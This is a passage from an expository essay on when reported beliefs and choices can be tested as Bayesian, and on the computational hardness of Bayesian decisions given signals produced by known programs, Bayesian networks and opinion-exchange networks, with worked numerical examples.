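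The same condition appears in philosophy. Van Fraassen and Halpern (2016), in *Updating Probability*, require that an agent's opinions could be part of the opinions of a better-informed Bayesian. Their example, based on the United States Senate in 1994, has 44 Republicans, two of them women, and 56 Democrats, five of them women. An agent who knows all this learns that every woman has left, and conditions on it. The probability that a senator is a Republican becomes 42/93, or about 45%. A less informed agent, who thinks only about party, might also move from 44% to 45%. This matches the better-informed Bayesian's update, although it looks arbitrary because nothing the less informed agent has an opinion about has become certain. Van Fraassen and Halpern prove that such a Bayesian exists exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, with a positive weight on each.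 *Superconditioning* (2024) similarly extends an older result by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell to sets of possible posteriors.

### Signals that never arrive

The agent whose belief moves from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7 failed because the analyst assumed that it expected only two signals. Suppose that the two signals are equally common, but that the agent gives each a probability of only 0.25. It gives the other 0.5 to a third signal, which would lower its belief to 0.35. The average is now

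0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.5,

so the reports pass. The third signal never arrives, but the agent is only wrong about the world, and a Bayesian may be wrong about the world.

In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) shows how widely this excuse applies. He considers a large population of agents who start with the same belief, receive independent signals from the same source, and interpret them in the same way. The analyst sees everyone's belief before and after one signal, and so knows exactly how common each posterior is, but doesn't see what the agents believe about the signals.

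Let μ₀(D) be the probability that the agents first give to an event D, and let m(D) be the average probability that they give it afterwards. In the later version of the paper, Molavi proves that the reports are rationalizable as Bayesian if and only if there is some fixed number c such that, for every event D,

m(D) ≤ c × μ₀(D).

When there are finitely many states, the condition requires only that any state with a prior probability of 0 also has an average posterior probability of 0. If every state has a positive prior probability, any posteriors satisfy the condition. When there are infinitely many states, the condition also rules out cases where the agents raise the probability of some events by unboundedly large factors.

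In Molavi's example, the agents start by giving the hypothesis a probability of 0.5. A quarter of them rise to 0.8 and the rest become certain it is true. Although nobody's belief falls, the reports are consistent with Bayesian updating, because the agents might have given a probability of 0.4375 to a signal that would have ruled the hypothesis out.

Molavi concludes that almost any non-Bayesian rule is indistinguishable from Bayesian updating with a mistaken prior about signals. Bayes' rule alone therefore predicts very little about reported beliefs. His assumptions about the population and the analyst's data strengthen the result because they make a non-Bayesian easier to detect. The result depends on a different assumption, that the analyst may attribute any beliefs about signals to the agents.

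A biased agent can often pass as Bayesian even without signals that never arrive. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) lists several common biases, including a partisan one that raises the correct posterior to some power. If the power is one half, the agent reports the square root of the correct posterior. Two equally common signals that should move a belief of 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 then produce reports of 0.95 or 0.32. These reports pass as Bayesian because 0.5 lies between them. The analyst would infer a Bayesian who expects the favourable signal only 29% of the time and gives it a probability of 0.55 if the hypothesis is true and 0.03 if it is false. The true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

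The same bias violates the condition when the evidence is weaker. If the correct posteriors are 0.7 and 0.3, the partisan reports 0.84 or 0.55, both above the prior of 0.5. The partisan therefore violates the condition only when even bad news raises its belief.

An agent whose belief reports pass as Bayesian also doesn't necessarily reason well. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show that when an agent has the wrong model of its signals, some non-Bayesian updating rules can do better than Bayes' rule. So an analyst who explains a strange report by supposing that the agent applied Bayes' rule to a wrong model has not shown that Bayes' rule was the best way to use that model.

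### What makes a real test possible

An analyst can properly test whether an agent follows Bayes' rule if the agent knows how often each signal occurs. A Bayesian's current belief equals the average of its possible next beliefs, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to the signals. Beliefs with this property form a martingale. If the agent's probabilities are correct, the analyst can compute the average from the true signal frequencies and compare it with the agent's current belief.

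John's beliefs about his blood test could pass as Bayesian. He starts with a 2.5% probability of being sick. A positive result has probability 7.25% and raises this to about 33%, while a negative result has probability 92.75% and lowers it to about 0.13%. Weighted by the probability of each result, the two updated beliefs average exactly 2.5%, which is where he started.

The agent whose belief moves from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.4 passes the martingale test only if the higher belief comes up 20% of the time. If both signals are equally likely, the average updated belief is 0.65, so either the agent does not follow Bayes' rule or it is wrong about the signals. The test alone can't show which. Molavi suggests that the test suits laboratory experiments, where the experimenter can control the signals and tell participants how often each one occurs. If the participants believe what they hear, the martingale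 property is the only restriction that Bayes' rule puts on their reports.

Shmaya and Yariv draw a similar lesson from experiments. If participants may believe anything about the experiment, their behaviour is always consistent with standard updating. An experimenter who limits what participants can believe, for example by generating the information during the session, can test whether they update correctly.

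*Divisible Updating*, by Cripps, studies updating rules that give the same final belief however the agent divides up its evidence. Under such a rule, reading two test results together has the same effect as reading one after the other. An agent using one of these rules can still overreact or underreact to evidence, but Cripps proves that any such rule with the martingale property is Bayesian.

The analyst can do without the true frequencies by asking the agent what it expects to believe next. Bohren and Hauser call the answer a belief forecast. They prove that an updating rule and a forecast can come from the same Bayesian, possibly one with a mistaken model, if and only if two conditions hold:

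- The average of the forecast equals the current belief.
- The agent expects the same posteriors that can actually occur. It must not rule out any that do occur, or expect any that never do.

An agent whose current belief is 0.5 fails if it expects to move to 0.9 or 0.4 with equal probability, because its expected later belief is 0.65, not 0.5. The analyst can see this without knowing how often either signal really occurs. An agent that instead expects 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 with probability 0.8 passes, but may still be badly wrong about the signals.

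Forecasts also help the analyst identify which Bayesian model fits the agent. Suppose a belief of 0.5 can move to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.4. The average posterior is 0.5 if these values have probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, but also if they have probabilities 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. The analyst needs the forecast as well as the posteriors to know which set of probabilities the agent has in mind. Bohren and Hauser show that the updating rule and the forecast together determine a unique model, apart from differences between signals that lead to the same posterior.

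This separates mistakes about future signals from mistakes in interpreting signals that have already arrived. The difference matters when an agent must decide whether to pay for information, because that decision depends on what the agent expects to learn.

### Testing the knapsack agent

The derivation below uses only Bossaerts and colleagues' formula for the averaging rule to work out how their agent performs. They do not report this result.

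The starting belief has no weight in the first trial, so the new belief in an item equals the first signal, which is 1 if the item is in the best set so far and 0 otherwise. A Bayesian can move from 0.5 to 0 or 1 if the signal is conclusive, but can't change that belief afterwards, because multiplying a probability of 0 by any likelihood gives 0.

The knapsack agent's belief does move away from 0. In the run of three draws that ended with the optimum, item 8 was missing from the first best set and present in the next two. The agent's belief that item 8 was in the optimum went from 1/2 to 0, then to 1/2, then to 2/3. This fails even Molavi's condition, because a state with probability 0 later gets a positive probability, so a mistaken prior about signals cannot explain it.

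The condition fails only when the agent's belief is exactly 0 or 1. At any belief b strictly between 0 and 1, it holds because one signal raises the belief and the other lowers it.

It is easy to keep the agent away from 0 and 1. The agent can count its prior of 0.5 as one earlier observation, which changes the weight on the newest signal from 1/t to 1/(t + 1). If k of the first t signals were 1, its belief is then

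(0.5 + k) / (t + 1).

This is never exactly 0 or 1. The table shows both versions for item 8.

| Trial | Signal for item 8 | Belief under the original rule | Belief under the repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.625 |

The repaired reports match those of a Bayesian who thinks that each item has an unknown chance of giving a signal of 1, the same in every trial, and that the item belongs in the optimal knapsack with that same chance. The Bayesian's prior over this chance is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half. After k signals of 1 in t trials, the Bayesian's probability that the item belongs is exactly (0.5 + k)/(t + 1). An agent can follow the repaired rule by keeping one count for each item, so it can be described as Bayesian without doing much computation.

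However, this Bayesian has very odd beliefs about arithmetic. Its current belief in an item must equal its probability that the next signal for that item will be 1. After the three draws, item 1 has given signals of 1, 1 and 0, so the repaired belief in it is also 0.625. The best set found so far is now the optimum, items 2, 5 and 8, worth 375. The next signal for item 1 can be 1 only if the agent finds a knapsack that contains item 1 and is worth more than 375. No such knapsack exists, but the Bayesian gives a probability of 62.5% to finding one. Its belief in item 1 will fall in every later trial, first to 0.5 and then to about 0.42, but it will keep giving the item some chance of returning.

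An analyst who knows the solution can therefore reject the repaired agent under Bohren and Hauser's conditions, which don't allow the agent to expect posteriors that never occur, but not under Molavi's, which do. An analyst who doesn't know the solution can't easily tell which posteriors are possible, but can still ask the agent for a forecast. The agent fails if its belief in item 1 is 0.625 and it says that item 1 has only a 10% chance of being in the next best set.

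A simpler problem is that the ten beliefs, taken together, are inconsistent with the weight limit. The ten items weigh 597 in total, so an agent that gives each a 0.5 probability of being in the optimal knapsack expects that knapsack to weigh 298.5, which is over the limit of 265. The agent must therefore give some probability to sets that don't fit. Since no set weighs more than 597, that probability is at least (298.5 − 265) / (597 − 265), or about 10%. The agent could avoid this by starting each item at the share of the 82 filled knapsacks that contain it, because every belief would then be an average over sets that fit.

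That removes only the easiest errors. The items' values and weights already imply that 81 of the 82 filled knapsacks are not optimal. A prior that gives all 82 positive probability treats 81 arithmetically false claims as possibly true. The agent can eliminate overweight sets by addition, but it can eliminate all the wrong sets only by solving the problem. The agent can therefore pass as a Bayesian, but not as a logically omniscient one.

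The martingale test with true frequencies is useless for a single instance. If the agent keeps drawing at random, it will eventually find the optimum, and its belief in item 1 will always tend to 0. Its eventual beliefs then average 0, so the test rejects any agent that didn't start at 0, including one that began unsure about item 1 and learned the truth. A fairer test would average over many instances. If a computer generates knapsack problems and a certain item belongs in 30% of the solutions, an agent that knows this should start at 0.3, and its later beliefs in that item should average 0.3 across the instances.

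### Choices that look like expected utility

An analyst who sees choices instead of beliefs can also infer something about what a decision maker has learned, and *Rationalizable Learning* finds that the analyst can infer more by making further assumptions about the form of Bayesian learning. But for a hard problem, the more basic question is whether the agent could have computed the choices that the model attributes to it.

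Defenders of expected utility often answer that it is only an as-if model. In a well-known example, an expert billiard player aims as if he had solved the equations of motion, even though he may not know any physics.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors argue that as-if explanations must be tractable. This agrees with Bossaerts and colleagues' reply that an agent whose choices always match the solution must have found it. Habit, instinct and practice are also ways of getting from a problem to an answer, even if the agent is unaware of any calculation. If they quickly produced the best knapsack for every list of items, they would amount to a fast method for an NP-hard problem, unless the brain can do something that no ordinary computer can. The billiard player is a poor comparison because a computer can calculate a shot quickly.

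This reply is sound, but it depends on the word "always", and no analyst ever sees an agent face every possible list. The economist Federico Echenique and the computer scientists Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved that if any utility function explains a finite record of consumer choices, then so does one that the consumer could maximize in polynomial time.

A simple version for knapsacks shows why. Suppose an analyst has recorded m choices, and some ranking of sets, with no ties, explains them all. The analyst lists the chosen sets from best to worst by that ranking. An agent could then reproduce every recorded choice by taking the first set on the list that fits within the weight limit. This works because the chosen set fits, and if a higher-ranked one had also fitted, the ranking would not have explained the choice.

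This agent also maximizes a utility function. Let the utility of any set depend only on the highest-ranked listed set it contains, and be 0 if it contains none. If a set fits within the limit, every listed set inside it also fits, so no set that fits has higher utility than the first listed set that fits. Finding the maximum takes at most m checks, however many items there are.

Suppose the hiker's items A, B and C weigh 6, 5 and 5 kg, and she packs A alone when the limit is 10 kg and B alone when it is 5 kg. Both choices maximize a utility function that assigns 2 to any set with A, 1 to any set with B but not A, and 0 to every other set. Suppose instead that she packs A alone when the limit is 10 kg and B and C together when it is 11 kg. Both sets fit under both limits, so a utility function can explain these choices only if it assigns the two sets equal utility.

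The result weakens the claim that a record of choices can prove that someone solves hard problems, but it doesn't rescue the as-if defence in general. The analyst builds the list after seeing the choices, just as Molavi's analyst invents signals after seeing the posteriors. The list may contain nothing useful for a new collection of a hundred items, whereas the claim that the agent always maximizes a given utility implies a prediction for that collection too, and that prediction may require solving an intractable problem.

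The analyst also loses this freedom when something other than the hiker's choices fixes the utility. If she is going to sell what she packs, and A, B and C fetch $9, $7 and $6, then B and C together are worth $13. Packing A when the limit is 10 kg costs her $4, and if all she wants is money, the analyst can't explain that choice by supposing that she ranks the sets differently.

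## A signal produced by a known program

John could update on his blood test because he knew how often it gives a wrong result. People often know how a signal is produced without knowing its error rate. An investor, for example, may understand how a firm's condition, its bookkeeping, its managers' choices and its auditor's procedures lead to a published report. To apply Bayes' rule to that report, she needs the probability that a sound firm would publish it and the probability that an unsound one would. The process that produces the report determines both probabilities, but she may be unable to compute either.

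In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) asks whether an agent in this position can make the choices Bayesian theory requires. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, no fast method finds these choices for every procedure, even with two states, two actions and two possible signals. The agent can still do well on average by simulating the procedure many times, as long as the number of possible signals is small.

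### The program and the decision

Liu represents the procedure as a sampler, which is a circuit of simple logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT. The sampler takes in the state θ and a string R of r random bits, and puts out a signal s. Given the state and the random bits, the output is certain, so the likelihood of a signal is a matter of counting:

q(s | θ) = (number of strings R that produce s in state θ) / 2^r.

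Running the program once to produce a signal is quick. Working out how probable that signal was may be slow, because it means counting the random strings that produce it, and 200 random bits can form about 1.6 × 10^60 strings.

The agent's decision rule is a selector, an algorithm that takes the program's text and the signal as inputs and returns an action. A selector is tractable if it always runs in time polynomial in the combined length of its inputs. The same selector has to work for every program.

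Everything else stays fixed: the states, the actions, the prior and the utilities, which must all be positive. So the difficulty can't come from having many options, as it does for the hiker and in Modibo Camara's work on choice, or from limited memory, as it does in Andrea Wilson's work.

Suppose the firm is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the investor can buy or sell its shares. She gets 2 if her action matches the state (buying a sound firm or selling an unsound one) and 1 if it doesn't. If p is her probability that the firm is sound, the expected payoff is 1 + p from buying and 2 − p from selling, so she should buy when p is above one half.

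The hiker and John each illustrate one kind of uncertainty, and the investor has both. She cannot work out whether the firm is sound by thinking about the program. The likelihoods, however, follow from the program, so a logically omniscient investor would already know them.

### Choosing the best action every time

Liu's first theorem shows that, if P ≠ PP, a tractable selector that always picks a Bayes-optimal action exists if and only if one action is best in every state. When one action is always best, the agent can ignore the signal. The investor has no such action, so no tractable selector can always choose correctly for her.

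PP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomized algorithm answers "yes" more than half the time exactly when "yes" is correct. The margin over one half may be too small for repeated runs to reveal the answer. The assumption P ≠ PP means that some of these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. This assumption is safer than P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies it.

The proof uses a problem called majority satisfiability, which is to decide whether a logical formula is true under more than half of the possible assignments of true or false to its variables. The answer is "yes" for "x or y", which is true under three of the four assignments, and "no" for "x and y", which is true under one. In the worst case, every known method takes time exponential in the number of variables.

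With the investor's payoffs, the argument goes as follows. Take any formula and write a program that can issue two reports, "clean" and "qualified":

1. The program picks a random assignment and checks whether it makes the formula true.
2. If it does, the program reports "clean" with probability 3/4 for a sound firm and 1/4 for an unsound one.
3. If it does not, the program swaps these two probabilities.
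4. Whenever the program does not report "clean", it reports "qualified".

Let z be the share of assignments that make the formula true. A sound firm gets a clean report with probability (3/4)z + (1/4)(1 − z) = 1/4 + z/2, and an unsound one with probability 3/4 − z/2. These add up to 1 and the states are equally likely, so after a clean report

p = 1/4 + z/2.

This is above one half exactly when z is. For "x or y" it is 5/8, so the investor should buy, and for "x and y" it is 3/8, so she should sell. Writing the program does not require knowing z. Anyone with a tractable exact selector could therefore solve majority satisfiability by writing the program, giving the selector a clean report, and checking whether it selects "buy".

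One gap remains. If exactly half of the assignments make the formula true, both actions are optimal and the selector's choice reveals nothing. Liu closes the gap with two extra coin tosses. Half of the time the program uses the formula as before. A quarter of the time it ignores the formula and proceeds as if it were true, unless every variable in the random assignment is false. In the last quarter it proceeds as if the formula were false. If N of the 2^m assignments make the formula true, then

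z = (2N + 2^m − 1) / 2^(m + 2).

The value z can equal one half only if 2N = 2^m + 1, which is impossible because 2N is even and 2^m + 1 is odd. With four variables, 8 true assignments out of 16 give z = 31/64, and 9 give z = 33/64. The selector's choice therefore now distinguishes a bare majority from an exact half.

In the same example, the investor may lose little by choosing wrongly. With 9 true assignments, p is about 0.508, and selling by mistake costs the investor 0.016 out of an expected 1.508, or about 1%. With 200 variables, the mistake in the closest case costs less than 10^−60. An investor who ran this program a few thousand times could estimate z well enough to lose almost nothing on average. As with exact obedience to Savage's axioms in the knapsack problem, the theorem shows that perfect decisions are intractable, but not that a bounded agent must do badly.

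### A guarantee after every signal

The second theorem allows the selector to make mistakes, provided it earns at least a fraction c of the best possible expected payoff after every signal that can occur. An agent who always takes the same action is guaranteed a fraction equal to the lowest ratio, across states, of that action's payoff to the best payoff available in the state. The agent's threshold is the highest fraction that any single action guarantees. An investor who always buys gets 1 instead of 2 when the firm is unsound, and always selling is no better, so her threshold is 1/2.

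Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, then a tractable deterministic selector can guarantee c if and only if c is no higher than this threshold. The investor can get a 50% guarantee without reading the report. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time selector can guarantee 51% for every program, just as none can guarantee 100%.

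The proof for two states shows that a selector with a 51% guarantee could decide satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of whether any assignment makes a given formula true. Setting the formula's first variable to true gives one shorter formula, and setting it to false gives another. A program then picks a random assignment for the remaining variables. It reports "clean" for a sound firm if the assignment makes the first shorter formula true, and for an unsound firm if the assignment makes the second one true. Otherwise it reports "qualified".

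Suppose only the first shorter formula can be made true. A clean report then proves that the firm is sound. Selling would earn 1 instead of 2, which breaks the guarantee, so the selector must buy. So if the selector sells, either the second formula can be made true or neither can, and the search can safely discard the first. If the selector buys, the search can discard the second for the same reason. Repeating this for each variable leaves a single complete assignment, which is easy to check. If it fails, no assignment works. The search calls the selector once per variable instead of checking every assignment.

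Simulation does not help with such a program. If 199 variables remain and only one assignment makes the first formula true, a sound firm gets a clean report with probability 1/2^199. The investor could run the program a trillion times and almost certainly never see one. She would lose half her payoff by misreading the report, but she will practically never receive it. The theorem is so strong because the guarantee must hold after rare signals like this one as well as after common ones.

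Randomizing improves the investor's guarantee a little. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to buy or sell, her expected payoff is 1.5 in either state, which is 75% of the maximum. Liu shows that, if RP ≠ NP, no fast randomized selector can guarantee more than the best such lottery after every signal. RP contains the problems for which a fast randomized algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. Randomizing does not help with exact choice, because every action the agent might draw would have to be optimal.

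### Good performance on average

An investor may reasonably care little about reports that almost never appear. The third theorem therefore averages over signals and requires the selector's average payoff to be at least a fraction c of a perfect Bayesian's average payoff from the same program. The threshold is the best average payoff without information divided by the average payoff with full knowledge of the state. The investor gets 1.5 without information and 2 with full knowledge, so her threshold is 3/4.

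The agent can again reach the threshold by ignoring the signal. Liu proves that, if BPP ≠ SZK, no tractable selector can guarantee more for every program. BPP contains the problems that a fast randomized algorithm answers correctly at least two thirds of the time. SZK contains the problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast checker that the answer is "yes" while revealing practically nothing else. The assumption that some problems in SZK lie outside BPP is stronger than P ≠ NP, but many computer scientists accept it, partly because several cryptographic systems depend on the difficulty of problems in SZK.

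One problem in SZK asks whether two sampling programs produce nearly the same outputs or clearly different ones. A standard technique sharpens the contrast until the two distributions either almost coincide or hardly overlap. The distance between them, called total variation, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no output in common. Suppose a sound firm issues a report from the first program and an unsound firm issues one from the second. For the investor, a perfect Bayesian would then earn

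1.5 + (distance)/2.

At a distance of 0.99, the highest possible average payoff is 1.995, so a selector that guarantees 80% of it must average at least 1.596. At a distance of 0.01, no selector can average more than 1.505. Running the programs many times and averaging the selector's payoff would therefore distinguish the two cases. A tractable selector with an 80% guarantee would thus solve a problem assumed to have no fast solution.

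The fourth theorem covers randomized selectors. A selector is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if with probability at least 1 − δ its random choices produce a rule that reaches the fraction c on average. The threshold and the assumption stay the same even if the selector can fail 99% of the time (δ = 0.99), because 219 independent tries have at least an 8/9 chance of including a good rule, and simulation can identify it.

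The percentages depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which Savage's theorem leaves open. Adding 100 to every payoff changes none of the investor's optimal choices, but it raises her threshold after every signal from 50% to 101/102, or about 99%, and her average threshold from 75% to 99.5%. The original figures therefore don't show that an investor with limited computing power loses a quarter of what she could earn. Wherever the zero is, no tractable selector can guarantee more over all programs than an agent who ignores the signal.

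### Simulating the program

The programs in the third and fourth proofs can produce exponentially many different signals. Liu shows that this is essential for PAC selectors. When the number of possible signals is small, a simple method gets the agent as close as it likes to the Bayesian average, short of exact equality.

The agent runs the program N times for each state and keeps the results. When the real signal arrives, it counts how often that signal came up in each state, uses the frequencies as likelihoods, and picks the best action. Suppose a report came up 240 times in the investor's simulations of a sound firm and 150 times in the same number of simulations of an unsound one. Her estimate of p is 240/390, or about 62%, so she buys. If the report she receives never came up in the simulations, she takes some default action.

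Proposition 1 gives a number of runs that is always enough. Let K be the number of possible signals, |A| the number of actions, U the highest utility, V the best average payoff without information, and C the sum of the squared prior probabilities. The agent earns at least a fraction c of the Bayesian average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ [2U²C / ((1 − c)²V²)] × (K log|A| + log(2/δ)),

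where the logarithms are natural. For the investor, U = 2, C = 1/2 and V = 1.5. With ten possible reports, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the first factor is 177.8 and the second is 10 × 0.693 + 3.689 = 10.62. Their product is about 1,888, so roughly 1,900 runs per state are enough. Even if she earned nothing in the unlucky 5% of cases, her expected payoff would be at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of the Bayesian's, well above the 75% that she gets by ignoring reports.

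The proof compares all the rules the agent could follow. Each rule assigns one of two actions to each of the ten reports, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 rules. The method uses the simulations to estimate how much each rule earns, then picks the rule with the highest estimate. With 1,900 runs, there is a 95% chance that all 1,024 estimates are within 0.075 of the true values. In that case, the chosen rule earns at most 0.15 less than the best one. Since the best rule earns at least 1.5, the loss is at most 10%.

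Each further possible report doubles the number of rules and adds about 123 runs per state:

| Possible signals | Runs per state that are enough |
|---|---|
| 2 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 124,000 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 129 million |
| 2^100 | 1.6 × 10^32 |

The number of possible signals can double with each added bit of length, so the method is practical for a credit rating but not for a report of many pages, unless the investor can first reduce the report to a few categories without losing much information. With ten reports, raising the target from 90% to 99% multiplies the number of runs by 100, to about 189,000. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% has a much smaller effect, increasing the runs from 1,900 to about 2,600.

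Liu also proves a lower bound for agents that use the program only by running it. The proof uses the investor's decision with all payoffs halved. The signals come in pairs, and in each pair one signal is slight evidence for one state and the other signal is slight evidence for the other state. Seeing one pair reveals nothing about the direction of the next, so the agent has to learn each direction separately, and the number of runs must grow in proportion to K/(1 − c)². Both bounds grow at this rate, but working through the constants in the two proofs gives a ratio of about 40,000 between them for large K, so an agent may need far fewer runs than the table suggests.

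Sampling works much better here than drawing random knapsacks did because the frequencies estimate the probabilities that enter Bayes' rule. Each run of the program is a draw from the relevant distribution, so a hundred more runs improve the estimate. Random knapsacks gave the agent no such estimate of which items belong in the best one. The agent's goal also matters. The signals that simulations miss are usually rare, and the signals they misjudge are usually ones for which the options are almost equally good, so neither kind of error lowers the average payoff much. In contrast, a nearly correct answer could be costly for the agent that held securities on knapsack items. When the investor must interpret one very rare report correctly, as in the second theorem, simulations are as unhelpful as random knapsacks because she again needs one lucky draw among a vast number.

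The investor could have produced the simulated reports before the firm published anything, so they are not evidence about the firm. She learns from them only what the program already implied. Simulation is thus computation, though it looks like learning from data. When signals are few, this makes Bayes' rule with estimated likelihoods a realistic model of a bounded agent. Sampling can give only a probabilistic guarantee, because any finite set of random runs has some chance of being unrepresentative. It is unknown whether a deterministic selector can do as well as sampling. Liu conjectures that a tractable one exists when signals are few, but has no proof.

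### What kind of program is hard

Liu concludes that the results justify models of bounded rationality and models in which Bayesian inference is costly. The results justify these models only in part, because all four theorems are about the worst case. They rule out a single fast selector that works for every program, but the investor may need to understand only one program. John's test is also a program, and anyone can read its error rate off the description. The ten securities that gave independent good and bad signals were just as simple. Liu lists features that may make other programs easy, such as symmetry, likelihoods that are quick to evaluate, and signals that the agent can summarize in a few numbers.

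The hard programs contain logical formulas chosen for their difficulty, and the proofs give no reason to think that accounting procedures or drug trials resemble them. A firm that wanted to confuse investors might have a reason to build such a program. Liu raises this possibility as a subject for later work, but has not shown that a firm could make a given set of likelihoods harder to compute just by rewriting the program.

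Like NP-hardness, the theorems are asymptotic, so they set no minimum time for a program of any given length. The paper is a preprint dated 31 August 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. In the two-state case, the arguments about exact choice and guarantees after every signal are simple enough for a reader to check, while the average-case argument relies on established theorems about SZK.

### Earlier results on Bayesian networks

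Computer scientists had known since the 1990s that probabilities can be hard to compute from a compact description. The usual description is a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows lead to each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete outcome is the product of the relevant entries. Describing ten yes-or-no variables generally takes 1,023 numbers, but a network in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 40. Even with so compact a description, computing the probabilities an agent wants may take a long time.

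Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that this is essentially because a network can encode a satisfiability problem. In the encoding, a fair coin toss sets each variable of a formula, and further variables compute the formula's truth value from the tosses. The probability that the last variable is true is then the share of assignments that make the formula true, which is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

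Computing that probability amounts to counting assignments. In *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, Chavez and Cooper (1990) describe inference as hard for #P, the class of such counting problems. Deciding whether a probability exceeds some threshold is PP-complete, according to *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018), so it is among the hardest problems in PP, the class in Liu's first theorem. It remains PP-complete if the network's only logical operation is AND, or if it is OR, according to *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016).

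Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating conditional probabilities is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is absolute or relative. If the true probability is 0.3 and the permitted error is 0.1, an absolute approximation must lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and a relative one between 0.3/1.1 and 0.3 × 1.1, or about 0.27 and 0.33. A fast randomized method for finding either would exist only if every problem in NP were also in RP, which few theorists believe.

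Conditioning on evidence makes absolute approximation hard. By simulating the network, the agent can quickly get a rough estimate of how often a variable is true overall. To estimate how often it is true given some evidence, the agent can use only the runs in which that evidence occurs, which may be one in 2^200. The investor has the same problem because the clean report is very rare.

In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a large class of networks in which inference is easier. Huggins describes their condition as a limit on how strongly a variable can depend on its parents. This dependence is measured, for each value of the variable, by the ratio of its highest to its lowest probability across all settings of the parents. If a variable is true with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the ratio is 3 for "true" and 2 for "false". When the largest ratio in the network is at most polynomial in the network's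 size, a fast randomized algorithm gives a good relative approximation. Huggins concludes that inference becomes hard when variables are close to deterministic. The logical operations in Liu's programs are completely deterministic, so the programs fall outside this class.

After these results, it is not very surprising that exact choice is hard for an agent that has only a program. Liu shows that in the worst case, choosing between two actions is no easier than computing a probability, even though the agent needs to know only which side of a boundary the probability lies on. This holds even for a decision that never changes and a program with two signals. The results on average payoffs are a larger step beyond Cooper, Dagum and Luby, because they separate an agent that can rely on simulation from one that cannot.

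### Inferring from what other people do

Other people's behaviour can also be a signal whose origin is known but whose likelihood is hard to compute. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies a group of Bayesians who want to know which of two states is true. Each may receive a private signal. In every round, each person announces which state seems more likely, then updates on the announcements they can observe. Everyone knows who observes whom and how reliable each private signal is. Repeated votes in a jury are an example.

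Inference is easy in the first two rounds because each person's first announcement reveals their private signal. These signals are independent given the state, so observers can combine their likelihoods. Later announcements are harder to interpret because they may rest on the same information.

In a small example, Ann, Bob and Cat each receive a signal that is positive with probability 0.4 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0. Dan and Eve receive no signal, but Dan observes Ann and Bob, and Eve observes Bob and Cat. One positive and one negative signal have probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in state 1 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in state 0, so Dan and Eve each announce state 1 if they learn of at least one positive signal. Fay observes only Dan and Eve, and both announce state 1.

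Fay has to consider all five combinations of signals that would lead to these announcements: only Bob's signal was positive, exactly two of the three were, or all three were. Their total probability is 0.496 in state 1 and 0.363 in state 0, which gives state 1 a probability of 58%. If she treated the two announcements as independent, she would get 61%, because she would count Bob's signal twice.

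With n people in place of Ann, Bob and Cat, there may be exponentially many combinations of signals. The people form a graph, with a line between two of them whenever some intermediary like Dan observes both. If every intermediary announces state 1, the people with positive signals must include at least one end of every line, which makes them a vertex cover. It is NP-hard to tell graphs that have a cover with at most 85% of the vertices from graphs in which every cover has at least 99.9%. Hązła and colleagues choose the signals so that Fay's belief depends on which kind of graph she faces. Small covers are much more probable than large ones, because most signals should be negative in either state. If a small cover exists, Fay can therefore be almost sure that at most 99.8% of the signals were positive. Otherwise, at least 99.9% were. With one more person who has a strong opposing signal,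 Fay should be nearly certain of one state in the first case and of the other in the second.

Even a rough estimate of her belief would answer the NP-hard question, so the difficulty doesn't come from a close call, as it did in Liu's exact choice. The result also holds when people announce their exact probabilities instead of the likelier state, and when random errors flip some of the announcements. The same researchers strengthened the result in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018). PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, and theorists believe it is much larger.

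Bayesian updating is tractable for some groups. It takes polynomial time if signals follow a joint normal distribution and people announce their full beliefs. It is also tractable when people choose from a finite set of announcements and everyone can directly observe anyone who influences the people they observe. Fay could then see Bob's announcement instead of inferring it from Dan's and Eve's.

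These are also worst-case results, and the hard cases involve combinations of signals that have exponentially small probability. Hązła and colleagues explain that their method can hardly avoid this because the private signals in the hard cases encode a small vertex cover. If such signals were common, anyone could find the cover by drawing signals at random, and the problem would not be hard. It remains an open question whether updating is hard for typical signals.

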